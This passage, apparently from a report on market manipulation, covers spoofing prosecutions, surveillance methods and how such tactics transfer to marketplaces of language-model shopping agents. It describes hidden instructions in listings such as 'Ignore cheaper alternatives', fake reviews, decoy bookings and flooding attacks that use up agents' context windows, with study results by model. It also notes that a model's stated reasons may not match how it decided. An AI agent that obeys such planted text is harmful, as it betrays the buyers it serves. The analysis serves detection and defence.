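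### Can a program be deceived?

Defendants in these cases sometimes argue that nobody can deceive a machine. To deceive someone normally means to make them believe something false, and a pricing formula has no beliefs. Timber Hill's program received accurate reports of trades and did what its programmers had told it to do. On this view, a firm that leaves such a program running has made an open offer and cannot complain when someone accepts it.

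Germany and Britain have both changed their laws so that someone who commits fraud cannot escape conviction just because the victim had automated the decision. German courts could not convict someone of ordinary fraud unless a person had been misled, so in 1986 the German parliament created a separate offence of computer fraud. Under Britain's Fraud Act of 2006, a false statement can count as made when someone submits it to a system designed to respond to communications, even if no human is involved.

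One can ask whether a signal that a program received was false or misleading, and whether it changed what the program did. Both questions make sense even if the program has no beliefs.

| Signal | False or misleading? | Did it change what the program did? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia's large orders | Misleading about his intentions | Yes | Convicted |
| Larsen and Veiby's small trades | Real trades, but misleading about demand | Yes | Acquitted |
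| The Peraire-Buenos' bait | No, according to Clarke | Yes | Acquitted |
| The Peraire-Buenos' false data | Yes | No | Acquitted |
| Eisenberg's purchases | A real market price, though he had caused it | Yes | Acquitted of wire fraud |

None of the acquittals rested on the view that programs cannot be deceived. Clarke's ruling, if anything, suggests that they can. She rejected the false data as a basis for fraud because the data had not affected the software's behaviour, which implies that a false statement to a program can be material if the program acts on it. That reasoning would not have helped the brothers if the software had checked the data and been misled.

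The presence of rules explains the results better than the idea that orders can deceive and completed trades cannot. The Norwegian judges found Larsen and Veiby's small trades misleading and still acquitted them. Coscia traded on a regulated exchange under a statute that described his conduct, while Eisenberg and the Peraire-Buenos used systems that had almost no rules for their users. Larsen and Veiby fit this explanation less well, because they traded on a regulated exchange under a very broad law, and only a narrow majority voted to acquit them.

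Contract law raises a related problem when both parties are programs, because courts sometimes need to determine what a party knew. Singapore's highest court considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they were an obvious mistake. The court held that a program of this kind only follows its instructions, so the court must look at its programmer's knowledge. The programmer had not known that such a mistake would occur or tried to exploit one, and the exchange had no right to reverse the trades.

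That solution suits Timber Hill's program, whose designers could have predicted every price it would quote. It is much less suitable for a language-model agent, because the agent's developers do not choose its answers one by one and its user may have given it only a general goal.

### When a seller misleads a buying agent

Most shopping agents will deal with merchants outside any regulated exchange. The anti-spoofing provision and Article 12 will not apply to a seller of laptops, so a buyer must rely on more general law.

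An outright lie is the easiest case. Suppose a buying agent orders a laptop that the merchant's catalogue lists as having 32 gigabytes of memory, when it has 16. The buyer could normally claim that the laptop does not match its description, without proving that the merchant meant to deceive anyone. Nearly all US states have adopted a model law under which programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it, so the merchant would struggle to deny the contract on the grounds that only an agent had read the catalogue. A deliberate lie could also be wire fraud, and under Clarke's approach it would be material if it could change the agent's choice.

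Consumer law also covers much of this conduct. Since October 2024, a US rule has prohibited businesses from buying or selling fake reviews. It would apply to a merchant who bought five-star reviews to attract agents with instructions like the one in Robinhood's dog-toy example, even if no human ever saw the reviews. Other consumer rules depend on whether a practice would mislead a reasonable consumer. Courts will have to decide how to apply that test when only software could see the message, or when an agent made an error that no attentive person would have made.

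The seller may also use an agent, which may generate a false claim that nobody at the company authorised. Fraud would then be hard to prove because no person intended to deceive, but the company could still be responsible for the statement. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about refunds from its website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

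Misleading conduct without an explicit lie is harder to deal with. A seller could have friends reserve most of the rooms in a small hotel, wait for buying agents to accept higher prices because of the apparent shortage, and then cancel the reservations for free. This is close to spoofing, but no statute bans a hotel booking that the customer intends to cancel. A court that followed *Vorley* might find that each booking implied a real wish to stay, while one that followed the Eisenberg ruling might find no such promise if the booking site expressly allowed free cancellation and had no rule against decoys.

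The law will probably protect an agent least when someone exploits it without misleading it. If an agent raises its offer by 5% after every refusal, a seller who has noticed this can keep refusing until the offers stop rising. People bargain this way too, and Webster's reluctance to punish traders for adapting to how a program behaves would apply even more strongly outside a regulated market.

A hidden instruction in a product description, such as "Ignore cheaper alternatives," is neither true nor false, so laws against misrepresentation don't clearly cover it. US consumer law also prohibits unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and regulators can enforce that ban without identifying a false statement. Hidden text that redirects a buyer's agent could plausibly count as unfair, but a seller might argue that the buyer could have avoided the harm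 by choosing a more secure agent.

An agent marketplace could settle many of these doubts by adopting terms of use that prohibit decoy bookings and hidden instructions. A seller who accepted the terms would have made an actual promise, so a court would no longer need to guess what a booking or listing implied. Both Clarke and Subramanian gave weight to the lack of such terms.

However, a marketplace's terms work only if they bind the people who use it, and agents complicate this too. Online services have usually assumed that a human reads the terms, or at least clicks to accept them. *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a warning to cryptocurrency businesses from the law firm Cahill, says this assumption "is breaking down" because agents may use a service, or send other agents to use it, on a very general instruction. A seller whose agent registered itself could claim never to have agreed to the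 ban on decoys. A marketplace can largely avoid that dispute by requiring an identified person or company to accept the terms before their agent may trade.

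## How exchanges and regulators found the manipulation

Laws against manipulation can be enforced only after somebody notices a suspicious pattern and works out who produced it. On an exchange, this depends mainly on surveillance, the inspection of recorded orders and trades. Investigators need a time-stamped record of every order, including those that never led to a trade, and of the account that placed it. A rule or statistical model can then pick out unusual sequences of orders, which investigators compare with other traders' behaviour. In most spoofing cases, they must also find evidence of the trader's intent.

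### From a list of orders to a suspicious pattern

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's market regulator, fined Coscia about $900,000 for his trading in oil futures on ICE Futures Europe, a London exchange. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) includes the following extract from the exchange's Brent crude oil records. The extract starts when Coscia's program places a small buy order.

| Time (milliseconds) | Coscia's program | Price per barrel | Lots |
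|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Places a buy order | $115.86 | 17 |
| 23 | Places a sell order | $115.89 | 122 |
| 122 | Places a sell order | $115.88 | 85 |
| 231 | Places a sell order | $115.87 | 54 |
| 232 | Buys | $115.86 | 3 |
| 234 | Buys | $115.86 | 14 |
| 257 | Cancels a sell order | $115.89 | 122 |
| 261 | Cancels a sell order | $115.88 | 85 |
| 265 | Cancels a sell order | $115.87 | 54 |

The program then did the same in reverse and sold the 17 lots at $115.88, for a total gain of $340 in less than a second.

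A list of completed trades would show only a purchase and a sale of 17 lots. A public feed of all orders would show the large sell orders too, but not that they came from the same trader as the buy order. Only someone with both the orders and the account identities could see the whole pattern.

A surveillance program could search those records for sequences that meet three conditions:

- an account has an order on one side of the book and at least five times as much on the other side;
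- the smaller order trades;
- the account cancels most of the larger quantity within a tenth of a second.

The example easily meets this invented rule, because the sell orders came to 261 lots, about fifteen times the buy order, and the last of them was cancelled 31 milliseconds after the purchase. But the rule would miss Sarao, whose layered orders often stayed in the book for many minutes. A longer time limit would catch some slower spoofers but also flag many honest market makers.

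### What Coscia's statistics can and cannot show

At Coscia's trial, prosecutors compared his large orders with his small ones, and his trading with other people's. The first two rows below come from the Seventh Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States v. Coscia* (2017), and the others from the FCA.

| Market and measure | Small orders | Large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange, filled | 35.61% | 0.08% |
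| ICE, filled | about 52% | 0.5% |
| ICE, Brent only, filled completely | 44.5% | 0.1% |
| ICE, Brent only, filled completely or partly | 63% | 3.5% |

A low fill rate on its own proves little, since high-frequency traders cancel nearly all their orders. The difference in fill rate between Coscia's small and large orders is more informative, because he placed both with the same software in the same markets. John Redman, ICE's director of compliance, testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with a single cancellation rate. Coscia placed 24,814 large orders on ICE between August and October 2011, and only about 120 traded.

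The size of the contrast between Coscia's small and large orders depends on what counts as a fill. His small Brent orders were several hundred times as likely as his large ones to trade completely, but only 18 times as likely to trade at least in part. A large order takes longer to fill, and his software cancelled the rest of an order after a partial fill. Most of the large orders also started behind the best price, where an honest order would trade less often too. The large orders seldom traded, but the fill rates don't show that Coscia never wanted them to.

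His order-to-trade ratio was 1,592%, against 91% to 264% for other traders. Here the ratio is his average order size divided by his average trade size, not the number of messages per trade. In the Brent extract, the four orders average 69.5 lots. Treating the 17 lots he bought as one trade gives a ratio of 409%, but treating them as two trades, of 3 and 14 lots, gives 818%. The comparison with other traders is therefore fair only if the analyst counted everyone's trades the same way.

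A high ratio can also have an innocent explanation. An investor might post an order for 1,000 lots that others fill ten lots at a time. If each trade counts separately, the ratio is 10,000%, even though the investor has cancelled nothing. A high ratio shows that a trader displays much more than they trade at once. It becomes suspicious when the fill rate is also very low.

Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. But about a third of the other traders' large orders were also cancelled or filled within a second, so an order's short duration does not by itself show that it was deceptive.

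The judgment's figure that Coscia made 96% of all cancellations of Brent futures orders on ICE over two months is probably wrong. Many fast firms trade Brent and constantly replace their quotes, so one person could hardly account for nearly all the cancellations. The FCA found that he cancelled 96.5% of his own large Brent orders without any trade, and the court may have confused the two measures.

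The Seventh Circuit accepted that no single piece of such evidence necessarily proves spoofing. The jury could convict because the statistics matched both what Coscia's programmer said the software was for and the software's cancellation rules.

### Who raised the alarm

Victims are sometimes the first to notice manipulation. At least one large firm stopped trading on ICE because Coscia's orders were harming its algorithms, according to the FCA. But anonymous trading limits what victims can do. In 2015 HTG Capital Partners, a Chicago trading firm, had to sue alleged spoofers in US Treasury futures without naming them.

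An exchange can look up the account behind an order. ICE used a monitoring tool to identify Coscia's layering, and he stopped using his programs when he learned of the exchange's concerns. He had traded from the United States on both American exchanges and a British-regulated one, so no single authority had jurisdiction over all of his trading. The FCA's newsletter *Market Watch* (2013) describes how the regulator worked with the CFTC and CME Group, which took action over his US trading.

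British firms must also report suspicious transactions. The FCA received 20 reports about manipulation in 2007 and 100 in 2012. In 2012 it also received 918 about insider dealing and misuse of information. It attributed much of the overall increase in reports to its own efforts, including visits to firms, so manipulation did not necessarily become five times as common.

The CFTC pays whistleblowers, including outsiders, 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. One whistleblower, a trader who had studied order data from the day of the Flash Crash, alerted the CFTC to the orders that turned out to be Sarao's.

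### Linking several accounts to one person

Mingran Wang, the trader who manipulated thinly traded depositary receipts, tried to defeat surveillance by splitting the scheme between two brokers. He placed his false orders through one account at the first broker and his genuine orders through three accounts at the second, often using the one in his wife's name (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The first broker could see someone cancelling small orders for no obvious gain, while the second could see what looked like ordinary purchases and sales.

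A regulator with both sets of records could look for pairs of accounts that repeatedly act together. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that an unrelated account trades on the opposite side within an hour of a suspicious order. The chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. A market with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so a search of all of them would have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing a false match. Wang spoofed more than 3,000 times, so investigators had far more than ten occasions to compare.

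The calculation assumes that the accounts are independent, but two strangers may follow the same news or use the same trading program, so regulators also need to know who controls the accounts. Sullivan & Cromwell do not explain how investigators first connected Wang's accounts. After they made the connection, brokerage records could show that two of the people involved were married, and Wang's computer contained a cover story for trading through both brokers. A search of his home also found a book called *How Stocks Are Manipulated*. This is much weaker evidence, since many honest people own such books.

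The Consolidated Audit Trail in the United States should make the first connection easier. The SEC required exchanges and the brokers' regulator to create it after the Flash Crash, when investigators had to assemble data from many sources. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It records each order for shares and listed options from the customer's instruction, through any changes, to the trade or cancellation. It does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded Coscia's or Sarao's orders.

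Each customer keeps the same identifier across brokers. A search for Wang's identifier should find the accounts he held at both firms. His wife would have a different identifier, but the system also links an account to anyone the broker has authorised to trade in it. If Wang used her password without being authorised, the records would not show that he was the one trading.

Brokers' clocks may differ from the official time by up to 50 milliseconds, so the records can show events at two brokers in the wrong order if they happened less than a tenth of a second apart. That would be a serious problem with a spoofer as fast as Coscia, who cancelled his orders about 30 milliseconds after trading, but it would make no difference with Wang, who waited minutes.

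The system has also become politically controversial, with critics objecting to how much information the government collects about private investors and to running costs of more than $200 million a year. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to submit most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still see that two accounts share an identifier, but must ask a broker whose it is. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the plan for splitting the costs between exchanges and brokers, and in September the SEC allowed the operators to drop some functions to save money.

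### Detection by machine learning, and false alarms

Fixed rules are easy to explain in court, but a trader who knows or guesses the thresholds can stay just outside them. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, Wang wrote in his notes that he should randomise his pattern, switch between securities and trade less often, even if he made less money. A machine-learning model can weigh many features of an order sequence at once, so it may still detect a scheme after a trader changes the details. Nasdaq introduced such a model for its US share market in 2019, with human analysts reviewing the alerts.

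Even an accurate model produces many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose an exchange examines a million order sequences, of which 100 are spoofing. Its model correctly flags 95% of these, or 95 sequences, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 10,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 95 | 5 |
| Legitimate trading | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one in 100 alerts is genuine. The model would have to flag only about one in 10,000 legitimate sequences for half of its alerts to be genuine.

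Analysts can do better by looking for accounts with repeated alerts. The model should flag about one of 100 sequences from an honest account, but about 95 of 100 spoofing sequences from a spoofer's account. However, false alarms are spread unevenly across honest traders. A legitimate strategy that resembles spoofing will set off the model repeatedly, so its owner may look as guilty as a real spoofer.

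A model also needs examples of spoofing to learn from, and confirmed cases are scarce. CME Group cited spoofing in 204 disciplinary notices between 2018 and 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Notices Held Steady in 2024*. These cases are also unrepresentative because they involve only people the exchange caught, so a model trained on them may fail to recognise more skilful spoofing.

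Researchers can create more examples in simulations, but Byrd's learning agent, described earlier, seldom set off a detector and still caused other programs heavy losses. Fabre and Challet tested whether an order could profitably mislead the market, but this is no substitute either, because many honest orders would probably meet that test.

### Messages and witnesses at JPMorgan

In September 2020 the bank JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in precious metals and US Treasury futures. The CFTC (2020) found that the spoofing lasted at least eight years and involved hundreds of thousands of false orders. The total consisted of more than $172 million in surrendered profits, restitution of $311.7 million and a fine of $436.4 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *JPMorgan pays $920 million, admits misconduct over market manipulation* (2020). The Justice Department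 reported that the bank also admitted wire fraud under an agreement that postponed prosecution for three years.

Compliance Week reported that the bank could not track spoofing before 2014 and that the tool it then added did not stop it. Investigators therefore had to reconstruct the traders' intentions from old orders, staff messages and the memories of former employees.

According to *JPMorgan's 'big hitters' of gold market face trial over spoofing*, a colleague of Gregg Smith, the top trader on the precious metals desk, told teammates that Smith was "bidding up on futures trying to get some off", which suggests Smith was placing buy orders to help with a sale. Prosecutors said Smith had an order to sell seven gold contracts and orders to buy 77. The orders were visible for 59 seconds before he sold three contracts and cancelled all the buy orders. "Appreesh," the colleague wrote, "that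 worked!"

The messages fit the trading records closely, but Smith did not write them, and neither mentions a plan to cancel. Smith and two other former employees went on trial in 2022. Banking Dive reported that prosecutors had no chats revealing the defendants' intentions, although they had used such messages in other spoofing cases. They relied on charts of orders and the testimony of former colleagues. The defence accused prosecutors of picking out a handful of suspicious trades.

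Christian Trunz, who had sat next to Smith for years, was one of the main witnesses. Fortune (2022) reported that he called spoofing "an open strategy on the desk" and described Smith rapidly clicking his mouse to place and cancel orders. Trunz had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so he had a motive to help them. But he could describe how people on the desk talked about the orders and taught each other to use them, which order records would not contain.

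The jury convicted Smith and Michael Nowak, who ran the desk, and acquitted the third defendant, Jeffrey Ruffo, a salesman. The Justice Department's *Former J.P. Morgan Traders Convicted of Fraud, Attempted Price Manipulation, and Spoofing* reports thousands of unlawful trading sequences.

### Two cases that failed

Similar evidence had failed to secure a conviction in an earlier trial. Prosecutors accused Andre Flotron, a former precious metals trader at the Swiss bank UBS, of conspiring with coworkers to spoof between 2008 and 2013. Two alleged co-conspirators testified against him, and an analyst presented some of his trades. The court had dismissed the other charges because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, and in April 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted him of conspiracy, the only remaining charge.

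Flotron's lawyers argued that the government had "cherry picked" his trades. Jurors do not give reasons, but A&O Shearman's *Connecticut Jury Acquits Former Trader Of Spoofing-Related Charges* (2018) concluded that they had apparently accepted this argument. Selected examples can make honest trading look like spoofing. Suppose an honest trader places 50,000 large orders over five years, and one in 1,000 is followed by a small trade on the other side and a quick cancellation. An investigator who searches for this pattern will find 50 examples, enough to fill several days of a trial. To assess them, a jury also needs to know how many orders the investigator searched and how often the same pattern occurs in other people's trading.

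The CFTC's case against Logista Advisors, an energy trading firm, and its chief executive ended before a trial. The regulator alleged in 2023 that the chief executive had spoofed across hundreds of trades in oil and gas futures between January and April 2020. The alleged false orders made up, on average, more than 80% of all lots at their price level when he entered them. The firm had settled a case in 2017 over its failure to prevent an employee from spoofing.

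In September 2025 the defendants asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial. They argued that the documents did not support the accusation and that the CFTC was relying mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures. They also said the orders were typical of fast-moving energy markets and could not be distinguished from the chief executive's other orders or those of similar traders. On December 15 the CFTC agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means it cannot bring the same claims again, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025).

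The court never decided whether the orders were false, so the dismissal does not establish that the defence was right. Coscia's large orders also made up a very high share of the quantity within five ticks of the best price, typically 75%. But prosecutors in his case could also show that his software cancelled an order after a partial fill, and they had testimony from the programmer who wrote it. If the defendants described the evidence in the Logista case accurately, the CFTC had little of that kind.

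### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

US authorities have recently brought fewer cases of many kinds. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, including 235 standalone cases, about 45% fewer than the 431 standalone cases it filed two years earlier. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion in payments. It also suspended trading in 13 securities of Asia-based companies because it suspected manipulation.

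These totals cover everything from accounting fraud to insider trading, so they do not show how many spoofers the SEC pursued. The lawyer Hodgkins attributes a drastic decline in enforcement to a policy of focusing on fraud rather than technical violations, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*. Spoofing is a form of deception, so spoofing cases might fall by less than the total under such a policy. The SEC sued Wang during this period.

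CME Group issued 127 disciplinary notices in 2025, up slightly from 120 in 2024. However, far fewer cited its rule on disruptive practices, which covers spoofing, according to Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025*. The drop could mean that traders are spoofing less, hiding it better or facing less scrutiny, and the number of notices is not enough to tell which.

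Most penalties are far smaller than JPMorgan's. Across all types of violation, the median fine in CME Group's notices between 2018 and 2024 was $40,000, although many notices also included trading bans. In May 2026 Sidney Lebental, a New York trader, agreed to pay $200,000 and stay out of the futures markets for a month over alleged spoofing in Treasury futures. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026).

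### What an agent marketplace would have to record

Exchanges already keep most of the records needed for surveillance, because they must match orders and settle trades. An agent marketplace may record only completed sales and payments, but it would need much more data to investigate a decoy booking or a misleading listing.

| What investigators need to know | Records required |
|---|---|
| What each agent saw, and when | Every offer, enquiry, booking and cancellation, with its time, and the exact text of each listing at that moment |
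| Who was responsible | The verified person or company behind each agent, and any shared payment details |
| Whether the behaviour was unusual | How often each participant's bookings and enquiries lead to a purchase |
| What the operator intended | The agent's instructions, any changes to them and the actions it took |

A seller can change the text of a listing in seconds, or show one version to agents and another to people. If the marketplace keeps only the latest version, a hidden instruction may be gone before anyone investigates. Exchanges have never had to preserve anything comparable, because an order is just a few numbers.

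Identity may be harder to establish in an agent marketplace than on an exchange. Opening a brokerage account requires identity documents, while a seller might create hundreds of agents in an afternoon. If each agent makes a single hotel booking and cancels it, none will have a suspicious record. The pattern appears only when the marketplace groups the agents by the person who controls them. That person could still hide by using friends' names, as Wang used his wife's.

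Comparisons with normal behaviour could also mislead investigators. An honest shopping agent might reserve rooms at five hotels, let its user choose one and cancel the rest. Its 80% cancellation rate might look alarming next to that of human customers. Investigators would learn more by checking whether the cancellations repeatedly came just after other buyers had paid higher prices at the same hotel, and whether the person behind the bookings was connected to the seller.

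Written instructions to an agent could provide better evidence of intent than most spoofing investigators get. An operator who told an agent to reserve rooms and release them once the price had risen would leave a plain-language version of Coscia's cancellation rules. But the operator might write only "get the best price for our rooms", and the agent might discover the tactic itself, much as Byrd's trading program learned to spoof. The agent's explanation would be less reliable evidence than written instructions, since a language model can give a plausible reason that has little to do with how it made the decision.

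A marketplace could deal with such cases through a rule that does not require intent. CME Group bans messages sent with "reckless disregard" for their effect on orderly trading. In February 2026, it cited this rule in a notice against Hertshten Group, a member firm, along with a rule that requires firms to supervise their employees and agents. An operator who kept running an agent after a warning about its bookings might break a similar rule, whatever the agent's original instructions were.

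The marketplace often won't have the instructions, because they are on the operator's computers or with the company that provides the model. It would have to require operators to keep them and hand them over in an investigation. Even then, a seller could place decoy bookings on one site and profit from the higher price on another. Each site would see only half of the scheme, as each of Wang's two brokers did, and agent marketplaces have no common audit trail to connect the halves.

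## Which tactics carry over to markets of language-model agents

Language-model agents may not react to false signals as trading programs do, so a marketplace needs to watch for the manipulation that works on its own agents. Researchers have begun to test how language-model agents react in simulated shops and exchanges. A tactic carries over if the false signal changes the agents' decisions and the sender gains more from that change than the signal costs.

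| Tactic | Aimed at a trading program | Aimed at a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| False demand (spoofing and layering) | Large orders that the sender will cancel | Decoy bookings, fake reviews, invented awards or sales figures |
| Flooding (quote stuffing) | Thousands of orders and cancellations a second | Many listings, offers or messages, or very long texts |
| Baiting | A trade that triggers a predictable price change | An offer or price that triggers a predictable reply |
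| Prompt injection | No counterpart | Instructions in a listing, message or news item |

Developers replace their models often, and a weakness in an old model may be gone from a new one. A date in brackets after a model's name shows when it came out.

### False demand in a marketplace

Suppose two equally good hotels charge $100 and $106 a night, and each has had 20 recent bookings. A simple buying agent scores each hotel as 0.1 times its number of recent bookings, minus its nightly price in dollars. The owner of the more expensive hotel gets friends to make 80 free bookings there, which they will cancel later.

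| | Hotel at $100 | Hotel at $106 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the false bookings | −98 | −104 |
| Score after the false bookings | −98 | −96 |

The false bookings add 8 points, which outweighs the $6 difference in price, so the agent now chooses the more expensive hotel. If the room costs $70 a night to provide, the hotel owner makes $36 a night from a guest who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, whereas a spoofer on an exchange gains only a slightly better price per unit.

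The owner also avoids the main risk of spoofing. Anyone could accept Coscia's false orders before he cancelled them, but nobody can turn a free booking into an unwanted purchase, so the h × L term in the formula for a spoofer's expected gain is zero. The false bookings block rooms, but the owner loses no revenue on nights when the hotel would have been half empty. The only remaining deterrent is the chance of a penalty.

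A language model has no fixed bonus for each booking, so researchers have to measure by experiment how much popularity affects its choices. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) did this in more than 113,000 trials for *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That increase measures the sentence's influence in money.

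The table gives the results for headphones with GPT-4o (May 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and a Claude Sonnet model.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 15.1% | 8.0% |
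| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

If customer claims affected GPT-4o's choice of hotels as they did its choice of headphones, a claim of 1,000 customers would be worth only $1.30 on a $100 room, too little to sell the room at $106. The next stronger claim would be worth $12.90, which is enough. The stronger claims changed both the number and the wording, so the word "best-selling" may matter more than the number. Either way, 80 extra bookings might not change GPT-4o's choice, although they easily change the simple scoring agent's.

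Claude Sonnet's figures are low partly because it reacted strongly to price. When prices were equal, it usually chose the headphones that experts recommended, so a false recommendation could decide its choice between similarly priced products. It also avoided products that were nearly sold out, choosing them 19% of the time at equal prices, while GPT-4o chose them 95% of the time. A seller who invents a shortage could therefore gain customers whose agents use GPT-4o and lose those whose agents use Claude Sonnet.

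GPT-4o's choices also depended on what a claim meant. The recommendation by audio experts offset a price increase of about 20% on headphones but less than 2% on a coffee machine. A formula based on order-book imbalance cannot distinguish relevant orders from irrelevant ones in this way.

Buecheler and colleagues treated every sentence as true, and a sensible shopper may well pay more for a popular product. Their figures indicate what a seller could gain from a claim the agent cannot check, but not whether an agent would recognise a false one.

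In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested lies in a more realistic setting. They simulated a market where customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, choose an offer and pay. Some businesses' descriptions included invented awards, fake reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants.

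Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) mostly resisted too, and a dishonest business typically received less than one of three possible payments. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025) and Qwen3-4B (July 2025), paid more to businesses that lied. Newer models were not always more resistant, since GPT-OSS-20B came out after GPT-4.1.

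These lies were fairly crude. One description urged customers in capital letters to join more than 50,000 others, and another listed a Michelin Guide feature and a James Beard nomination before it mentioned the food. A model that ignores such text may still believe a single plausible sentence of the kind that Buecheler and colleagues used. Well-written fake reviews may be even harder to recognise. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither humans nor machines can distinguish fake product reviews from real ones. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents favoured products with better ratings and reviews, though how strongly they did so varied widely between models.

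*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) let buyers learn from other buyers' experience. Twelve agents sold used cars to twelve buying agents over 50 rounds, and buyers voted on whether each car matched its description. One dishonest seller controlled three, six or nine of the twelve seller identities and advertised poor cars as better ones. Whenever an identity's share of positive votes fell below 30%, the seller replaced it, at no cost, with a new one that started at 80%.

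The buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, all released in the six months before the study. The dishonest seller took less than 5% of all revenue with three false identities and 10% to 17% with nine. With nine, one might expect a share of 75% if buyers chose at random and all cars cost the same. But poor cars may have sold for less, in which case the share of bad purchases would be higher than the share of revenue.

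The buyers protected themselves partly by buying less. Purchase attempts fell from about ten a round when there were three false identities to six when there were nine. The honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations while the false identities' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently.

False demand also works on language-model agents, but its effect varies more than on an exchange. Everyone who uses the order-book formula gets the same result, whereas the same claim that a product is popular can offset a price increase of about 13% with one model and less than 2% with another.

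### False orders on a simulated exchange

There is much less evidence on how language-model traders react to false orders. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tests many other attacks on trading agents but explicitly excludes spoofing, layering and quote stuffing.

Lopez-Lira did show the order book to simulated traders. In the example described earlier, an agent valued a share at $28 when the market price was $29. It could see offers to sell 13,200 shares and bids for only 5,900. The imbalance was about −0.4, both across all these orders and at the best bid and offer alone, so a program using the formula would have predicted a fall. The agent expected the price to stay at about $29 because of "market stability" and did not mention the imbalance in its explanation.

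A false order might have had no effect on this agent, but one reply is not enough to establish that, and a written explanation may omit something that influenced the decision. The agents in this market also followed their instructions closely, so an agent told to trade on supply and demand might have reacted quite differently.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran markets of 20 or 24 agents with fourteen different models. The agents traded a share always worth 14 units, which they could calculate by dividing its average dividend (0.7) by the interest rate (5%). When buy orders exceeded sell orders in one round, the price tended to rise in the next.

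The agents apparently could not see each other's orders, so spoofers probably could not have exploited this. Ouyang and Sui gave each agent past prices, trading volumes and its own records. The imbalance probably predicted prices because agents that wanted to buy in one round often still wanted to buy in the next.

The agents did react to past prices. If the price had risen by 10% in the latest round, their forecast return over the next ten rounds was about 6 percentage points higher, although the share's true value never changed. They also traded in line with their forecasts more closely than human investors usually do. A spoofer might therefore mislead them indirectly, by placing false orders that cause faster programs to push up the price. The agents would see only the price rise and might expect it to continue.

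### Flooding an agent with offers

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. It may make worse choices long before that window is full.

Bansal and colleagues increased the number of businesses in each set of search results from three to 100. They measured customers' gain as the value of meals that met all their requirements minus the prices they paid. The gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (August 2025) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the test probably understates what it can do.

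Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw. The researchers suspect that long lists led some agents to start conversations with unsuitable businesses. Those conversations filled the context window and produced early offers that the agents were too ready to accept. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on the list, but this did not lead to better choices.

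No one was attacking the agents in this test, but a seller could produce the same effect by registering dozens of useless businesses. Like a quote stuffer, the seller would profit only if the confusion led to more favourable trades. This is easier if the seller's extra listings also offer something for sale, as in the used-car market, because each one gives a confused agent another chance to make a bad purchase.

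In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested a deliberate attack on a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024). Each agent produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. Agents could trade through a neutral mediator, which prevented either side from taking the other's goods without delivering its own. Attackers joined in stages from round 51 and numbered 16 by round 151.

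In the strongest attack, the attackers sent 766 trade proposals that they did not intend to honour, partly to use up the honest agents' context windows. They also sent 1,099 private messages to make honest agents distrust each other. The honest agents gained 13.3% less in total than in a run with simpler attackers that only cheated. Between rounds 51 and 100, the honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, compared with 1,912 in the other run.

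This is weak evidence for flooding. The proposals and messages came to about 12 a round, less than one for each honest agent, so their content probably did more harm than their number. Ng and Shen also ran each version of the attack only once. In the first version, the honest agents gained 14% more than with the simpler attackers, perhaps because the new attackers gave them more trading partners. If results can vary that much, chance could explain much of the 13.3% loss.

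The shopping results are better evidence that too much material can degrade an agent's choices. They also suggest that the damage depends heavily on the model, so a seller would need to know which model an agent uses before paying for large numbers of listings.

### Replies that a baiter can predict

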